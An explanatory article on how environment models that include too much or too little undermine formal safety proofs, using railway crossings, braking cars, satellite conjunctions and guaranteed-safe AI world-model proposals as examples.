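# Environment models that include too much or too little in provable AI safety guarantees

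## What does a safety proof assume about the world?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody chose to run, a proof covers every case that the mathematics describes. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, railway systems and aircraft collision-avoidance software, and researchers now want comparable guarantees for AI systems that learn and act on their own. For a system that acts in the physical world, the mathematics must also describe the trains, weather, drivers or whatever else the system will meet. A person or, increasingly, a program has to write that description, and if it is wrong, the system may fail to meet the requirement even though the proof contains no errors.

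### The conditional form of a guarantee

Every provable safety guarantee has the form "if the environment behaves as the model describes, then the system meets its specification." Platzer (2019) writes this as P → [α]Q in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The formula means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of α, a short program that describes both the controller's decisions and the physics they act on.

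Platzer's running example is a bouncing ball. The claim is that a ball dropped from height H always stays between the ground and H. The formula for this claim is false until he adds the assumptions that the ball starts at rest (a ball thrown upward would pass H), that gravity pulls downward, and that each bounce returns exactly the speed of impact. He can then prove the claim. But no real ball bounces back at full speed, so the theorem is correct and covers no real ball. Real balls also stay below the height they fall from, but proving that takes a more general theorem with different assumptions.

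The *environment model* is the mathematical description of everything outside the system that the proof relies on. The *safety specification* is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, in this example that the ball stays between the ground and H. A *verifier* is whatever establishes that the system meets the specification within the model, usually a program that finds or checks a proof. An *environment assumption* is a condition the guarantee depends on, such as the perfect bounce. If it fails, the proof doesn't show whether the system is safe. Platzer stated that assumption explicitly, but his model also makes *tacit assumptions*, which are built into its form without being listed. For example, his equations leave out air resistance, and the floor never moves.

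Models also have to allow for what the modeller doesn't know. Platzer remarks that it is hard to know what the car in front will do and when. A *nondeterministic* model lists several possible behaviours (the car brakes, the car accelerates) without giving them probabilities, so the proof has to hold for each one.

Three lines of research build on guarantees of this kind, and guaranteed-safe AI is the most ambitious. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in critical uses should carry a quantitative guarantee built from a safety specification, a verifier and a "world model", its name for the environment model. Its examples range from translating computer code to managing the climate. The world model may return a set of probability distributions when nobody can justify a single one, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

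Shields are a narrower idea, for agents that learn by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield as a component that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions. Engineers compute it in advance from a specification and a coarse model of the environment. The shield has to look ahead. For example, it must brake a car heading for a cliff long before the edge. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, and users don't have to write or even inspect it.

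Platzer's own field is verified controllers, which are control programs for vehicles, robots and aircraft. Each has a proof that covers both the program's decisions and the resulting physical motion.

### One level crossing, two errors

A railway level crossing is small enough to work through completely, and computer scientists have long used it to compare proof methods. In *The Generalized Railroad Crossing*, Heitmeyer and Lynch treat the trains and the gate as the environment and the computer as the system to design. They require the gate to be down whenever a train is in the crossing and up when no train is near. Without the second requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a gate that always stayed down would meet the first.

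Suppose a railroad crossing has a sensor 1,200 m up the line and gates that take 20 s to close. The controller receives no signal until a train reaches the sensor, so the gates close in time only if the fastest train takes more than 20 s to cover the 1,200 m, which means its speed must be below 60 m/s. In *The Railroad Crossing Problem*, Gurevich and Huggins (1998) state the general condition as d_close < d_min, where d_close is the closing time and d_min is the shortest approach time. They point out that if the closing time is longer, no controller can guarantee safety.

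Suppose the engineers model a top speed of 50 m/s. The fastest modelled train takes 24 s to arrive, the gates close with 4 s to spare, and the proof succeeds. Then a real train travelling at 70 m/s arrives in 17 s, 3 s before the gates finish closing. Every step of the proof was valid, but the model was *underinclusive*, meaning that it left out at least one possible behaviour of the real environment that matters to the property proved.

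Now suppose instead that no train on this line exceeds 50 m/s, but the engineers are cautious and model a top speed of 100 m/s. That leaves only 12 s, which is too short for the gates to close. No controller that ever raises the gates can then be proved safe, so the crossing must stay closed to road traffic. The two properties together have become an *unrealizable specification*, one that no controller can satisfy against every behaviour the model allows. This model is *overinclusive* because it allows behaviours that the real environment cannot produce.

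Some excess is harmless. If the modelled top speed is 58 m/s, the fastest train takes just under 21 s and the proof still succeeds, although no train on the line runs that fast. Engineers deliberately aim for a *sound overapproximation*, a model that contains every relevant real behaviour and possibly more. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield's model to be conservative in this sense, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask the same of the world model where feasible.

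A model that includes too much can also do intermediate harm, weakening the guarantee without keeping the crossing closed forever. Heitmeyer and Lynch observe that the gates must start closing early enough for the fastest train and stay down for the slowest. Suppose the model allows speeds from 20 to 50 m/s, so that trains arrive between 24 and 60 s after the signal. The gates must start down within 4 s of the signal, and drivers may then wait 56 s for a slow train. If the model also includes trains at 5 m/s, that wait becomes 236 s. If no train is really that slow, no driver ever waits that long, but the engineers can no longer prove a limit below 236 s.

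A single model can include too much and too little at once. A model that gives trains a top speed of 100 m/s allows speeds that are far too high, yet it may still assume that every train trips the sensor. Gurevich and Huggins state this assumption as a "completeness" condition, that there are no trains other than the ones the sensors detect. A maintenance trolley too light to trip the sensor would fall outside the model, however high the speed limit. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes the same problem with traffic lights that rely on metal detectors under the street and miss bicycles.

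Whether an omission makes a model underinclusive depends on the property being proved. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes an example from a model of ARM processors. The processor manual marks some results as "UNKNOWN" and lets them vary from moment to moment, but the model assigns them one fixed, unspecified value. Other researchers had used the model to prove that one process cannot leak data to another, and Murray and van Oorschot think the discrepancy probably does no harm there. But the same model would let someone prove that an instruction returns the same UNKNOWN value every time, which is false of real chips. They suggest that treating these values as nondeterministic would have been more accurate. Finding the discrepancy requires closely reading about 7,000 lines of formal definitions.

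### Four places where a verified system can go wrong

When a collision happens at a verified crossing, the fault could lie in the environment model, the specification, code outside the proof, or the proof checker, and the collision alone does not show which.

If the specification requires the gates to be down only while the *front* of a train is in the crossing, a controller may raise them while the carriages are still passing, and the proof will still be valid. Smith gives the example of a program that must split a number C into two factors. Its specification asks only for A and B such that A × B = C, so given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer then forbids the answer 1, and a later version returns −1 and −14. The model of arithmetic is correct in both versions, but the specification leaves out part of what the programmer wanted.

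Unverified code is any code that the proof assumes is correct, such as the operating system or the driver for the gate motor. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a post shared by bumbledraven (2026), describes two bugs that a programmer found in software with a machine-checked proof. One let attackers put the program out of service and came from a missing specification. The other was a memory error that came from the C++ runtime, supporting code that the proof assumed was correct.

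The proof checker can have bugs too. Lean is a widely used language for machine-checked proofs, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) reported a flaw in its core checker that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reported another, found by Ramana Kumar. Either flaw let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. The checker is still the easiest of the four places to guard, because checkers are small. Dalrymple and colleagues put the necessary code at a few hundred lines, and the critical core of Platzer's prover, KeYmaera X, has fewer than 2,000. People can read that much code and run a second, independent checker on the same proof.

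The boundary between unverified code and the environment is partly a matter of convention, since the proof relies on assumptions about both. A practical way to tell them apart is by what has to be fixed when an assumption fails. If a motor driver is faulty, its code has to be fixed, but if a train runs at 70 m/s as its builders intended, the model of the railway has to be changed to allow that speed.

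### Why a proof cannot detect its own mismatch with the world

A more powerful verifier cannot catch a wrong top speed, because the proof takes that speed as an assumption. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish deductive statements, which follow by logic from axioms and definitions, from inductive ones, which people infer from observation and which a later observation can overturn. A proof about a model is deductive, but the statements "no train here exceeds 50 m/s" and "this crossing is safe" are inductive.

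So no observation can refute a sound proof. When the fast train reaches the half-closed gates, the theorem "if no train exceeds 50 m/s, the gates close in time" is still true. The collision refutes the premise that no train exceeds 50 m/s. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer, an attack that changes a computer memory cell without writing to it. Formal models of software tacitly assume that only a write to a cell can change it. A successful attack violates this assumption, so the machine is insecure even though the proof is still valid.

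The distinction is much older than computing. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, trace it through the philosophy of science and borrow an illustration from A. J. Ayer. Several geometries are internally consistent but disagree with one another. In each one, anything that fits the definitions obeys the theorems. Finding out which geometry fits physical space requires measurement, because no theorem can settle it.

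Platzer points out that if you rename the file bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and run the prover, the proof still succeeds but makes no car safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) makes the same point more favourably, stating that because the method is rigorous, the validity of its results depends only on the quality of the model. Smith notes that a simulation also runs inside a model, so it tests the program against the model but doesn't test whether the model matches the world. For example, a crossing simulator that limits trains to 50 m/s will never produce a faster one.

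Proofs are still useful. Gerwin Klein, who worked on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, explained that its proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so people looking for weaknesses can concentrate on what remains. At the crossing, an inspector who trusts the proof can skip the controller's code and check how fast the trains run. But as Murray and van Oorschot point out, even experts cannot check an assumption that nobody has written down.

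Murray and van Oorschot separate conditions that operators can enforce from hypotheses about the domain that they can only hope are right, such as hardware performing to its specification. Expectations about what an attacker can do form a further group. If a model assumes that no train exceeds 50 m/s, a railway can make that true by fitting every train with a speed limiter. This may be cheaper than a new sensor, but the proof then relies on the limiter.

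Everything else can only be checked by observation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states that measurements are the only way to check whether a model represents the environment faithfully, and it builds *runtime monitors*, programs that compare observations with the model while the system operates. At the crossing, a monitor could use a second sensor 100 m further out. Any train that travels between the two sensors in less than 2 s is faster than the model allows. Although a monitor can cancel a bad command before it reaches the motor, it cannot slow a train. Even if the gates start to close when the train reaches the outer sensor, a train at 70 m/s reaches the crossing in under 19 s, and the gates need 20 s to close.

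## When does a proof about the model carry over to the real system?

The proof for the 50 m/s crossing failed when a train came through at 70 m/s. A proof that used a top speed of 58 m/s still held, even though no train on the line ran that fast. A short argument about sets explains the difference and covers most, but not all, of what engineers want to prove about safety.

### The containment rule

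Call one complete course of events a *behaviour*. In one behaviour of the crossing, a train trips the sensor, the gates finish closing 20 s later, and the train arrives 4 s after that. Let W be the set of behaviours that the real environment can produce, and let M be the set that the model allows. Two lines then carry the proof over to the real crossing:

Every behaviour in M has the required property, and every behaviour in W is also in M.

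Therefore every behaviour in W has the property.

The verifier proves the first half of the first line. The second half, W ⊆ M, is a claim about the railway that somebody has to establish by observation. A single real behaviour outside M breaks the inference because the proof doesn't cover it, but this need not mean a collision. For example, a train at 55 m/s exceeds the model's 50 m/s limit, but it takes almost 22 s to arrive and the gates close in time, so the crossing is safe for that train even though nobody has proved it.

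Adding behaviours to M makes the property harder to prove, perhaps impossible, but anything the engineers do prove about the larger set is also true of every subset of it. This is why modellers follow the rule "when in doubt, include more", and why guaranteed-safe AI proposals call for overapproximation.

*The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) formally defines a sound abstraction. It describes a system as a set of states, with arrows showing which state can follow which, some starting states, and labels recording the relevant facts about each state. An abstraction merges states into groups, and all the states in a group must have the same labels. One group has an arrow to another exactly when some state in the first has an arrow to some state in the second, and the starting groups are those that contain a starting state. Every path through the detailed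 system then has a matching path through the groups, with the same labels in the same order, and this would remain true if there were extra arrows between groups.

Merging states usually adds behaviours to the model. Suppose engineers record the position of a 50 m/s train once a second and, to keep the model small, divide the 1,200 m approach into 12 segments of 100 m. In one second the train either stays in its segment or enters the next. The real train alternates between the two, but the merged model doesn't require this. The modelled train can therefore enter a new segment every second and arrive after 12 s, as if travelling at 100 m/s. The gates need 20 s, so the proof fails.

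The engineers can't conclude anything definite about the railway from this failure, because the behaviour that caused it may exist only in the abstraction. The usual response is to refine the abstraction and check again, a loop that Godefroid sets out in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*. With 24 segments of 50 m, the train can advance at most one segment a second, so it needs at least 24 s and the proof succeeds.

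A computer can check that the 12-segment model covers the detailed one because both are mathematical objects, but the railway is a physical system, so a computer can't check in the same way that the detailed model covers it.

### Powers the system does not have

The containment rule applies to properties that every behaviour must satisfy. Designing a controller involves a different kind of claim, that the controller has *some* choice that keeps the system safe.

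A car braking from speed v at deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. From 20 m/s, that is 22 m at 9 m/s² and 40 m at 5 m/s². Suppose there is a wall 30 m ahead and the model lets the controller choose any deceleration up to 9 m/s², but the road is wet and the real car can manage only 5 m/s². The model includes every motion the real car can make, since it also allows gentler braking. A program searching the model for a safe controller will find one that brakes at 9 m/s² and stops with 8 m to spare. On the wet road, the same command produces only 5 m/s², and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

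A safe controller is harder to find when the environment has more options and easier to find when the controller has more. The engineers can keep the same range of decelerations and make the model safe by having the environment, rather than the controller, choose from it. If the controller can only command full braking and the environment then picks any deceleration from 5 to 9 m/s², a controller proved safe in that model has to start braking at least 40 m from the wall.

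The condition that gets this right is *alternating simulation*. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, credit a 1998 paper by Alur and co-authors with proving that it is enough to transfer any controller from a model to the real system. Gleizer, Madnani and Mazo (2022), in *A Simpler Alternative*, define it by pairing model states with real states. Paired states must look the same from outside, and every real starting state needs a partner among the model's starting states. Each pair must also pass the following test:

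For every action the controller can take in the model, there is a real action such that every outcome the real environment can produce has a matching outcome in the model, and the resulting real and model states form another pair.

As Gleizer and colleagues put it, the real controller must be at least as powerful as the modelled one, and the modelled environment at least as powerful as the real one. The first car model fails this test because its action "brake at 9" has only one outcome, which no real action on a wet road can produce. The second model passes because the outcomes it allows for full braking include the real deceleration of 5 m/s².

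A controller designed on the model then works on the real system one step at a time. It looks up the action for the current model state, takes the matching real action, observes the result and moves to the model state paired with it. The model states along the way are all safe, and so are the real states that look like them.

These lookups can require a lot of computation, according to Calbert and colleagues. A stronger relation from 2016 lets engineers connect the model's controller directly to the real system through a quantizer, which converts each measured state into a model state, but it also restricts the kinds of controller they can build. Calbert and colleagues also prove the converse, that if an interface works for every possible controller designed on the model, the corresponding relation between model and system must hold. Engineers who trust such an interface are therefore assuming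 that the relation holds, even if they haven't checked it.

Alternating simulation in one direction still allows an overinclusive model, so a controller may exist for the real system even when none exists for the model. Gleizer and colleagues require the relation in both directions, so that a controller exists for the small model exactly when one exists for the detailed system. Their algorithm finds the smallest such model, which in their best case was 50 times smaller than the original. Because the method starts from a known detailed system, it removes errors introduced by simplifying that system but can't correct errors in how the system was described in the first place.

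Car makers face the braking problem with real numbers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define a safe following distance on the assumption that the car in front brakes as hard as it possibly can, while the car behind reacts late and then brakes only at its guaranteed minimum. With v_r and v_f as the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ as the reaction time and a_acc as the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, the distance is

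v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car's own braking, a_min,brake, has to be a low estimate, and the front car's braking, a_max,brake, a high one.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated minimum following distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a reaction time of half a second. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the rear car at no less than 0.6 g, the rear car must stay 40.5 m behind. If the rear car can guarantee only 0.3 g, the distance is 100.1 m, so a designer who assumes 0.6 g leaves it about 60 m too close. Underestimating the front car's braking is also dangerous, since a designer who assumes that it brakes at no more than 0.5 g would allow a gap of 8.8 m where 40.5 m is needed.

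Koopman and colleagues list many ways in which a car's own braking can be weaker than expected, including overheated brakes, water from a puddle and worn tyres. Allowing for all of them at once requires a long following distance. If the rear car might be on ice and the front car on a good surface, the distance grows to almost 700 m.

### Exits that exist only in the model

Suppose engineers modelling a railway crossing aren't sure whether a gate motor can lose power and let the gate swing up for a moment, so they include that behaviour. This is a cautious choice for proving that no car drives onto the track while a train is coming, because the proof must then cover gates that open at the wrong time. But suppose they also want to prove that a driver trapped between the closed gates can reach a safe exit. The model contains such a path because the gate may swing up. If the real gates never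 do this, the proof depends on behaviour that doesn't occur, and the driver has no way out.

"There is a path to safety" is true of M if M contains one suitable behaviour, but W may lack that behaviour even if all of W's behaviours are in M. Piribauer and Zschuppe give an even smaller example, a number that goes up or down by one at each step. A coarse abstraction has a path on which the number is zero after three steps, but a finer one doesn't.

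A proof that something is possible must rely on behaviours that the real system definitely has. Godefroid therefore puts two kinds of arrow in one model. A *may* arrow runs from one group of states to another if at least one state in the first group can lead to the second. A *must* arrow requires every state in the first group to have such a step. May arrows can include steps that the real system lacks, so they are used to prove claims about all behaviours. Must arrows can omit real steps and are used to prove that some behaviour exists. The result of checking a property can then be true, false or unknown. In the crossing model, the swinging gate would have a may arrow but no must arrow, so the claim about the trapped driver would be unknown.

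A three-valued check takes little extra computing. Godefroid shows that it can be done as two ordinary checks, an optimistic one that resolves every unknown in the property's favor and a pessimistic one that resolves every unknown against it. The property is proved if it holds in the pessimistic check and refuted if it fails in the optimistic one.

Even a must arrow shows only that the gate *can* open, so it may still be shut when the train comes. A useful guarantee would be that the driver can get out whatever the gate motor does, for example by pushing through a barrier designed to give way. This is again a claim about what the driver can do against the environment. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) combines the two ideas in abstractions that preserve winning strategies for both players.

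### Secrets hidden by events that never happen

Suppose Ann votes on one terminal and then Ben votes on another. An observer knows who voted first and sees two ballots arrive without names, one yes and one no. The engineers' model allows the network to deliver the ballots in either order. In that model the observer can't tell whose ballot is whose, so the engineers prove that the votes stay secret. But the real network always delivers messages in the order they were sent. The first ballot to arrive is therefore Ann's, and the observer learns how she voted, even though the model includes every real behaviour.

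What an observer can deduce from a program's behaviour depends on what else could have happened. In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic compare a program that sends out its secret input x with one that always sends 0. When x is 0, both programs send 0, but an observer who knows the code learns x only from the first.

They therefore define a fact as secret if, for every behaviour of interest, there is another that looks the same to the observer but differs in that fact. A secrecy proof depends on these alternative behaviours, so if they exist only in the model, the fact is not secret in the real system. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. *Refinement* means replacing a loose description with a more exact one that allows fewer behaviours. It preserves every property that each behaviour must satisfy on its own, but it can expose a secret by removing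 those alternatives.

Alur and colleagues repair the rule by adding a second condition. Everything an observer can see in the real system must still be possible in the model, but the real system must also be able to match, step by step, everything the model can do. If both conditions hold, any secret that stays hidden in the model also stays hidden in the real system. The network fails the second condition because it can't swap the ballots. Alur and colleagues show that standard model checkers can't express secrecy in this general sense, but existing tools can still check the two conditions.

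Matching in both directions is a strict requirement for an environment model because it rules out including extra behaviour just to be safe. The later paper *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021) treats the abstract model as a list of permitted information flows and requires that a refinement (a more exact description) reveal nothing else to the observer. It also covers refinements that add variables, which may open new side channels (ways of learning a secret indirectly, such as by timing a program).

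### Diluted probabilities

Many guarantees are about probabilities, such as a less than 1% chance of a collision. Suppose a modeller lists ten equally likely ways in which a signal fault can develop, and in one of them the gates stay up as a train arrives, so the estimated risk is 10%. To be cautious, the modeller adds ten harmless possibilities that happen to be impossible, and gives all twenty the same probability. The estimated risk falls to 5%, even though the longer list still contains every real outcome.

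Satellite operators have met a similar effect, which they call probability dilution. When two satellites are due to pass close to each other, analysts estimate their paths from tracking data and calculate the probability of a collision. Poor data spread the estimate over a wider region, and in most of that region the satellites miss each other. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that beyond a certain point, worse data make the calculated risk smaller.

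In the simplest version of the calculation, R is the combined radius of the two satellites and S is the uncertainty about their relative position. The collision probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and it is then 1 − exp(−R²/2S²). If S is ten times R, this is 0.5%, so the analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe even if they are about to collide. S is normally more than ten times R, because satellites are metres across and the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres.

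Setting a low alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem. A NASA group treated any probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions at a ratio of 10, 65% at a ratio of 20, and none above about 34.

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to one. When the data are too poor to support a belief in a collision, the remaining probability automatically goes to "no collision". Their theorem generalizes this to ordinary continuous distributions over an unknown quantity. If a region around the true value is small enough, the false statement that the value lies outside it will almost certainly receive a high probability. Such statements often don't matter in practice, and Balch and colleagues advise checking case by case, but the statement that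 two satellites will not collide is one that does matter.

Spreading out a distribution is sometimes correct. If a faulty thruster actually pushes a satellite in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely. The lower calculated probability is misleading when the spread instead represents the analyst's ignorance of the satellite's fixed path.

Using a set of distributions avoids this problem. In the signal-fault example, the modeller could keep the original distribution alongside the new one and report the highest risk in the set, which is still 10%. If the true distribution is in the set, the true risk is no higher than the highest risk in the set, and adding distributions never lowers that bound. The containment rule therefore works again, with distributions in place of behaviours. However, a very large set gives a bound close to 100%, which is true but useless. Dalrymple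 and colleagues allow either a set of world models or a distribution over them, but averaging over a distribution of models produces a single distribution again, which can dilute the risk in the same way.

Balch and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to draw a region of uncertainty around each satellite's estimated position and move a satellite whenever the regions overlap. Worse data mean larger regions and more manoeuvres, and the risk stays below a level the operator chooses.

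### When the model allows nothing

Removing behaviours from a model M makes more properties provable. In the extreme case, M is empty, and "every behaviour in M is safe" is true because no behaviour contradicts it. "Every behaviour in M ends in a collision" is true for the same reason. Logicians call such statements *vacuously* true. When P is a contradiction, Platzer's formula P → [α]Q is also vacuously true whatever Q is, because P is never satisfied.

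Two assumptions can each look reasonable and still contradict each other. Suppose one engineer at the crossing assumes that no train exceeds 50 m/s, and another, working from an old timetable, assumes that every train arrives within 20 s of tripping the sensor. To cover the 1,200 m from the sensor to the crossing in that time, a train has to average at least 60 m/s. No train can meet both assumptions, so the engineers can prove that the gates always close in time, even for gates that never move.

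A similar problem arises in transition systems, where "every next state is safe" is true of any state with no outgoing transitions. Piribauer and Zschuppe exclude such states by requiring every state to have a successor. They point out that in an earlier approach without this requirement, a system can always be refined until it has no transitions left.

A model can also allow many behaviours but leave out the ones the safety property is about. If no train in the model can get past the sensor, "the gates are down whenever a train is in the crossing" is true only because no train ever gets there. Engineers can guard against this by showing that the model allows at least one behaviour that meets all the assumptions and brings a train into the crossing. Some tools search for such vacuous proofs automatically.

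### One value in place of many

Most underinclusive models leave out only some of the real system's behaviours, and the omission can look like caution. For example, the ARM processor model that Murray and van Oorschot examined uses a single constant, ARB, to represent every result that the manual marks UNKNOWN. The model places no constraints on ARB, so a proof must hold whatever its value, which seems to account fully for the uncertainty.

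But ARB has the same value every time. If a program reads two UNKNOWN 32-bit results, a real chip may return any of 2⁶⁴ pairs of values, but the model allows only the 2³² pairs in which both values are equal, even though no line of the model states that they are equal. The same mistake is easy to make at the crossing. If the model gives both gates the same unknown closing time T, the engineers can prove that the gates always finish closing together, which is false. If it gives them separate times T₁ and T₂, each free to change from one closing to the next, the engineers can no longer prove this.

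Using nondeterminism instead, as Murray and van Oorschot suggest, would restore the missing behaviours. But it wouldn't automatically be safer for the isolation proofs built on this model, because isolation is a secrecy property. A model in which any value may appear as UNKNOWN would also fit a chip that returned leftover data from another process, just as the model that could swap ballots fitted the orderly network. The manual forbids UNKNOWN values from revealing data that a program couldn't otherwise read. A nondeterministic model would need that rule as a separate assumption, and the isolation proof would then hold only for chips that follow it.

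## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals ask of the world model?

Guaranteed-safe AI proposals need a model that contains the real behaviour of human bodies, power grids and the climate. These are harder to measure than the trains at a railway crossing, which engineers can also fit with speed limiters, and they are mostly impossible to limit. In the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the AI system submits an output, such as a plan or a DNA sequence, instead of acting on the world directly. A program often called a *gatekeeper* releases it only if the verifier has established that the output's consequences in the world model meet the safety specification.

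### The demand to cover every relevant effect

Guaranteed-safe AI proposals require the specification to encode the risks that society accepts. The world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and "if feasible" it should conservatively overapproximate them.

The phrase "all potential future effects" rules out an underinclusive model, but "if feasible" allows an approximation that may leave out real behaviour when nobody can build an overapproximation. The definition also gives no test for whether the list of relevant effects is complete.

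How much the world model must include depends on the specification. Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as "the system never prints this DNA sequence". To check "the system never makes anyone ill", the verifier needs a model of how outputs lead to illness. The second specification is closer to what people want but requires far more knowledge of the world.

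### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if developers could make it work. They don't mention the two modelling errors in the ranking, but most levels are more prone to one than the other.

| Level | World model | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions sit unstated in the training data and the code | Underinclusive, with no list to inspect |
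| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Underinclusive in situations unlike the training data |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | Underinclusive where nobody has proposed a model |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Underinclusive where the experts share a blind spot |
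| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Overinclusive about dynamics, possibly underinclusive about starting conditions |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | Overinclusive |

Level 0 has no world model because the developers haven't said what they assume, and Level 5 has none because they assume nothing. At Level 5, a crossing controller can meet the specification "never command the gates to open and close at the same moment", because no train can affect whether it does. But it can't meet "the gates are down whenever a train is in the crossing", because in some possible world the gate motor ignores commands. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest mixing levels, for example using Level 5 for a system's own sensors and something weaker for its interactions with people.

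At Levels 1 and 2, good predictions are not enough. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a model is safe.

Level 4 looks like the best compromise. Physicists have tested their theories thoroughly in the conditions that ordinary machines meet, so a model that provably contains everything those theories allow would contain every real behaviour in those conditions. The specification would also have to forbid moving the system outside them. But the laws of physics don't determine the system's initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. If the modeller gets those facts wrong, the model is underinclusive even if the abstraction proof is correct.

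They also place hand-written models, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous. Writing a model by hand makes its assumptions easier to read, but the car model that allowed braking at 9 m/s² on a wet road could also have been written by hand.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

Many specifications concern people, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. Such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which gives each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may be random.

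How well nondeterminism works depends on the size of the set of behaviours the model allows. Suppose a household robot needs one second to stop its arm and must never hit anyone. If the model allows people to move at up to 2 m/s, the robot may swing its arm whenever nobody is within 2 m of it. A child running at 4 m/s is outside the model and can get hit. A limit of 13 m/s covers every sprinter, but the robot can then move its arm only when nobody is within 13 m, which makes it useless in most homes. To choose a limit between these two, the modeller needs evidence about how people move around robots, which nondeterminism doesn't provide.

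People also change their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. A set that included all driver behaviour when the vehicles were launched could be underinclusive a year later.

Knightian uncertainty raises the same difficulty for probabilities. If the modeller's set of distributions includes one in which a new molecule is certainly toxic, the gatekeeper will block the molecule until evidence rules out that distribution. Blocking it is the right response to ignorance, but this will happen often in poorly understood fields.

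### Can anyone build such a model?

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that guarantees will only ever apply to simplified models. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the lander's onboard software would not cause it to fail, but they proved nothing about the physical descent. Dickson cites an analysis of Mars missions in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure, so a perfect software proof would not address the other 80%.

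His second objection is that nobody can measure the initial conditions. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Collecting the data would be just as hard. Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

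Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because the developers still have to convince everyone else that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they worked on the threats directly, listing what might go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

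Moving the safety problem from the AI to the world model can still help if the world model is easier to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a world model may be easier to understand than the AI that acts in it. But people can list all the rules of chess because they invented them, while nobody has a complete list of the rules that govern a cell.

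Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model must be accurate and need not be exact. For example, a model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees is accurate whether the real temperature is 20 or 49. The modeller then needs only bounds on the initial conditions, just as the crossing engineers need only the trains' top speed, not each train's speed.

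This answers Dickson's argument that a guarantee needs a complete simulation, but it doesn't show where a true bound comes from. Ammann's example is a check that a virus can't infect humans. A computer would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into the cell, the virus is not dangerous to humans. She notes that this check would also block some helpful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too.

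So the model is overinclusive about gene therapies. It avoids being underinclusive only if the list of human surface proteins is complete and the model of each pair never misses a real way for a virus to enter a cell. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biologists are close to this, and says that about 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown. Dickson adds that a DNA sequence can do harm without any virus entering a cell, for example if someone inserts it with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The property Ammann wants to prove doesn't cover that route, so a dangerous sequence could still pass the check.

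Ammann also proposes a way to block fewer therapies. Laboratories would develop an antibody against each fragment that could help a virus enter cells, and the gatekeeper would refuse only fragments that have no antibody. She concedes that this is beyond current capabilities.

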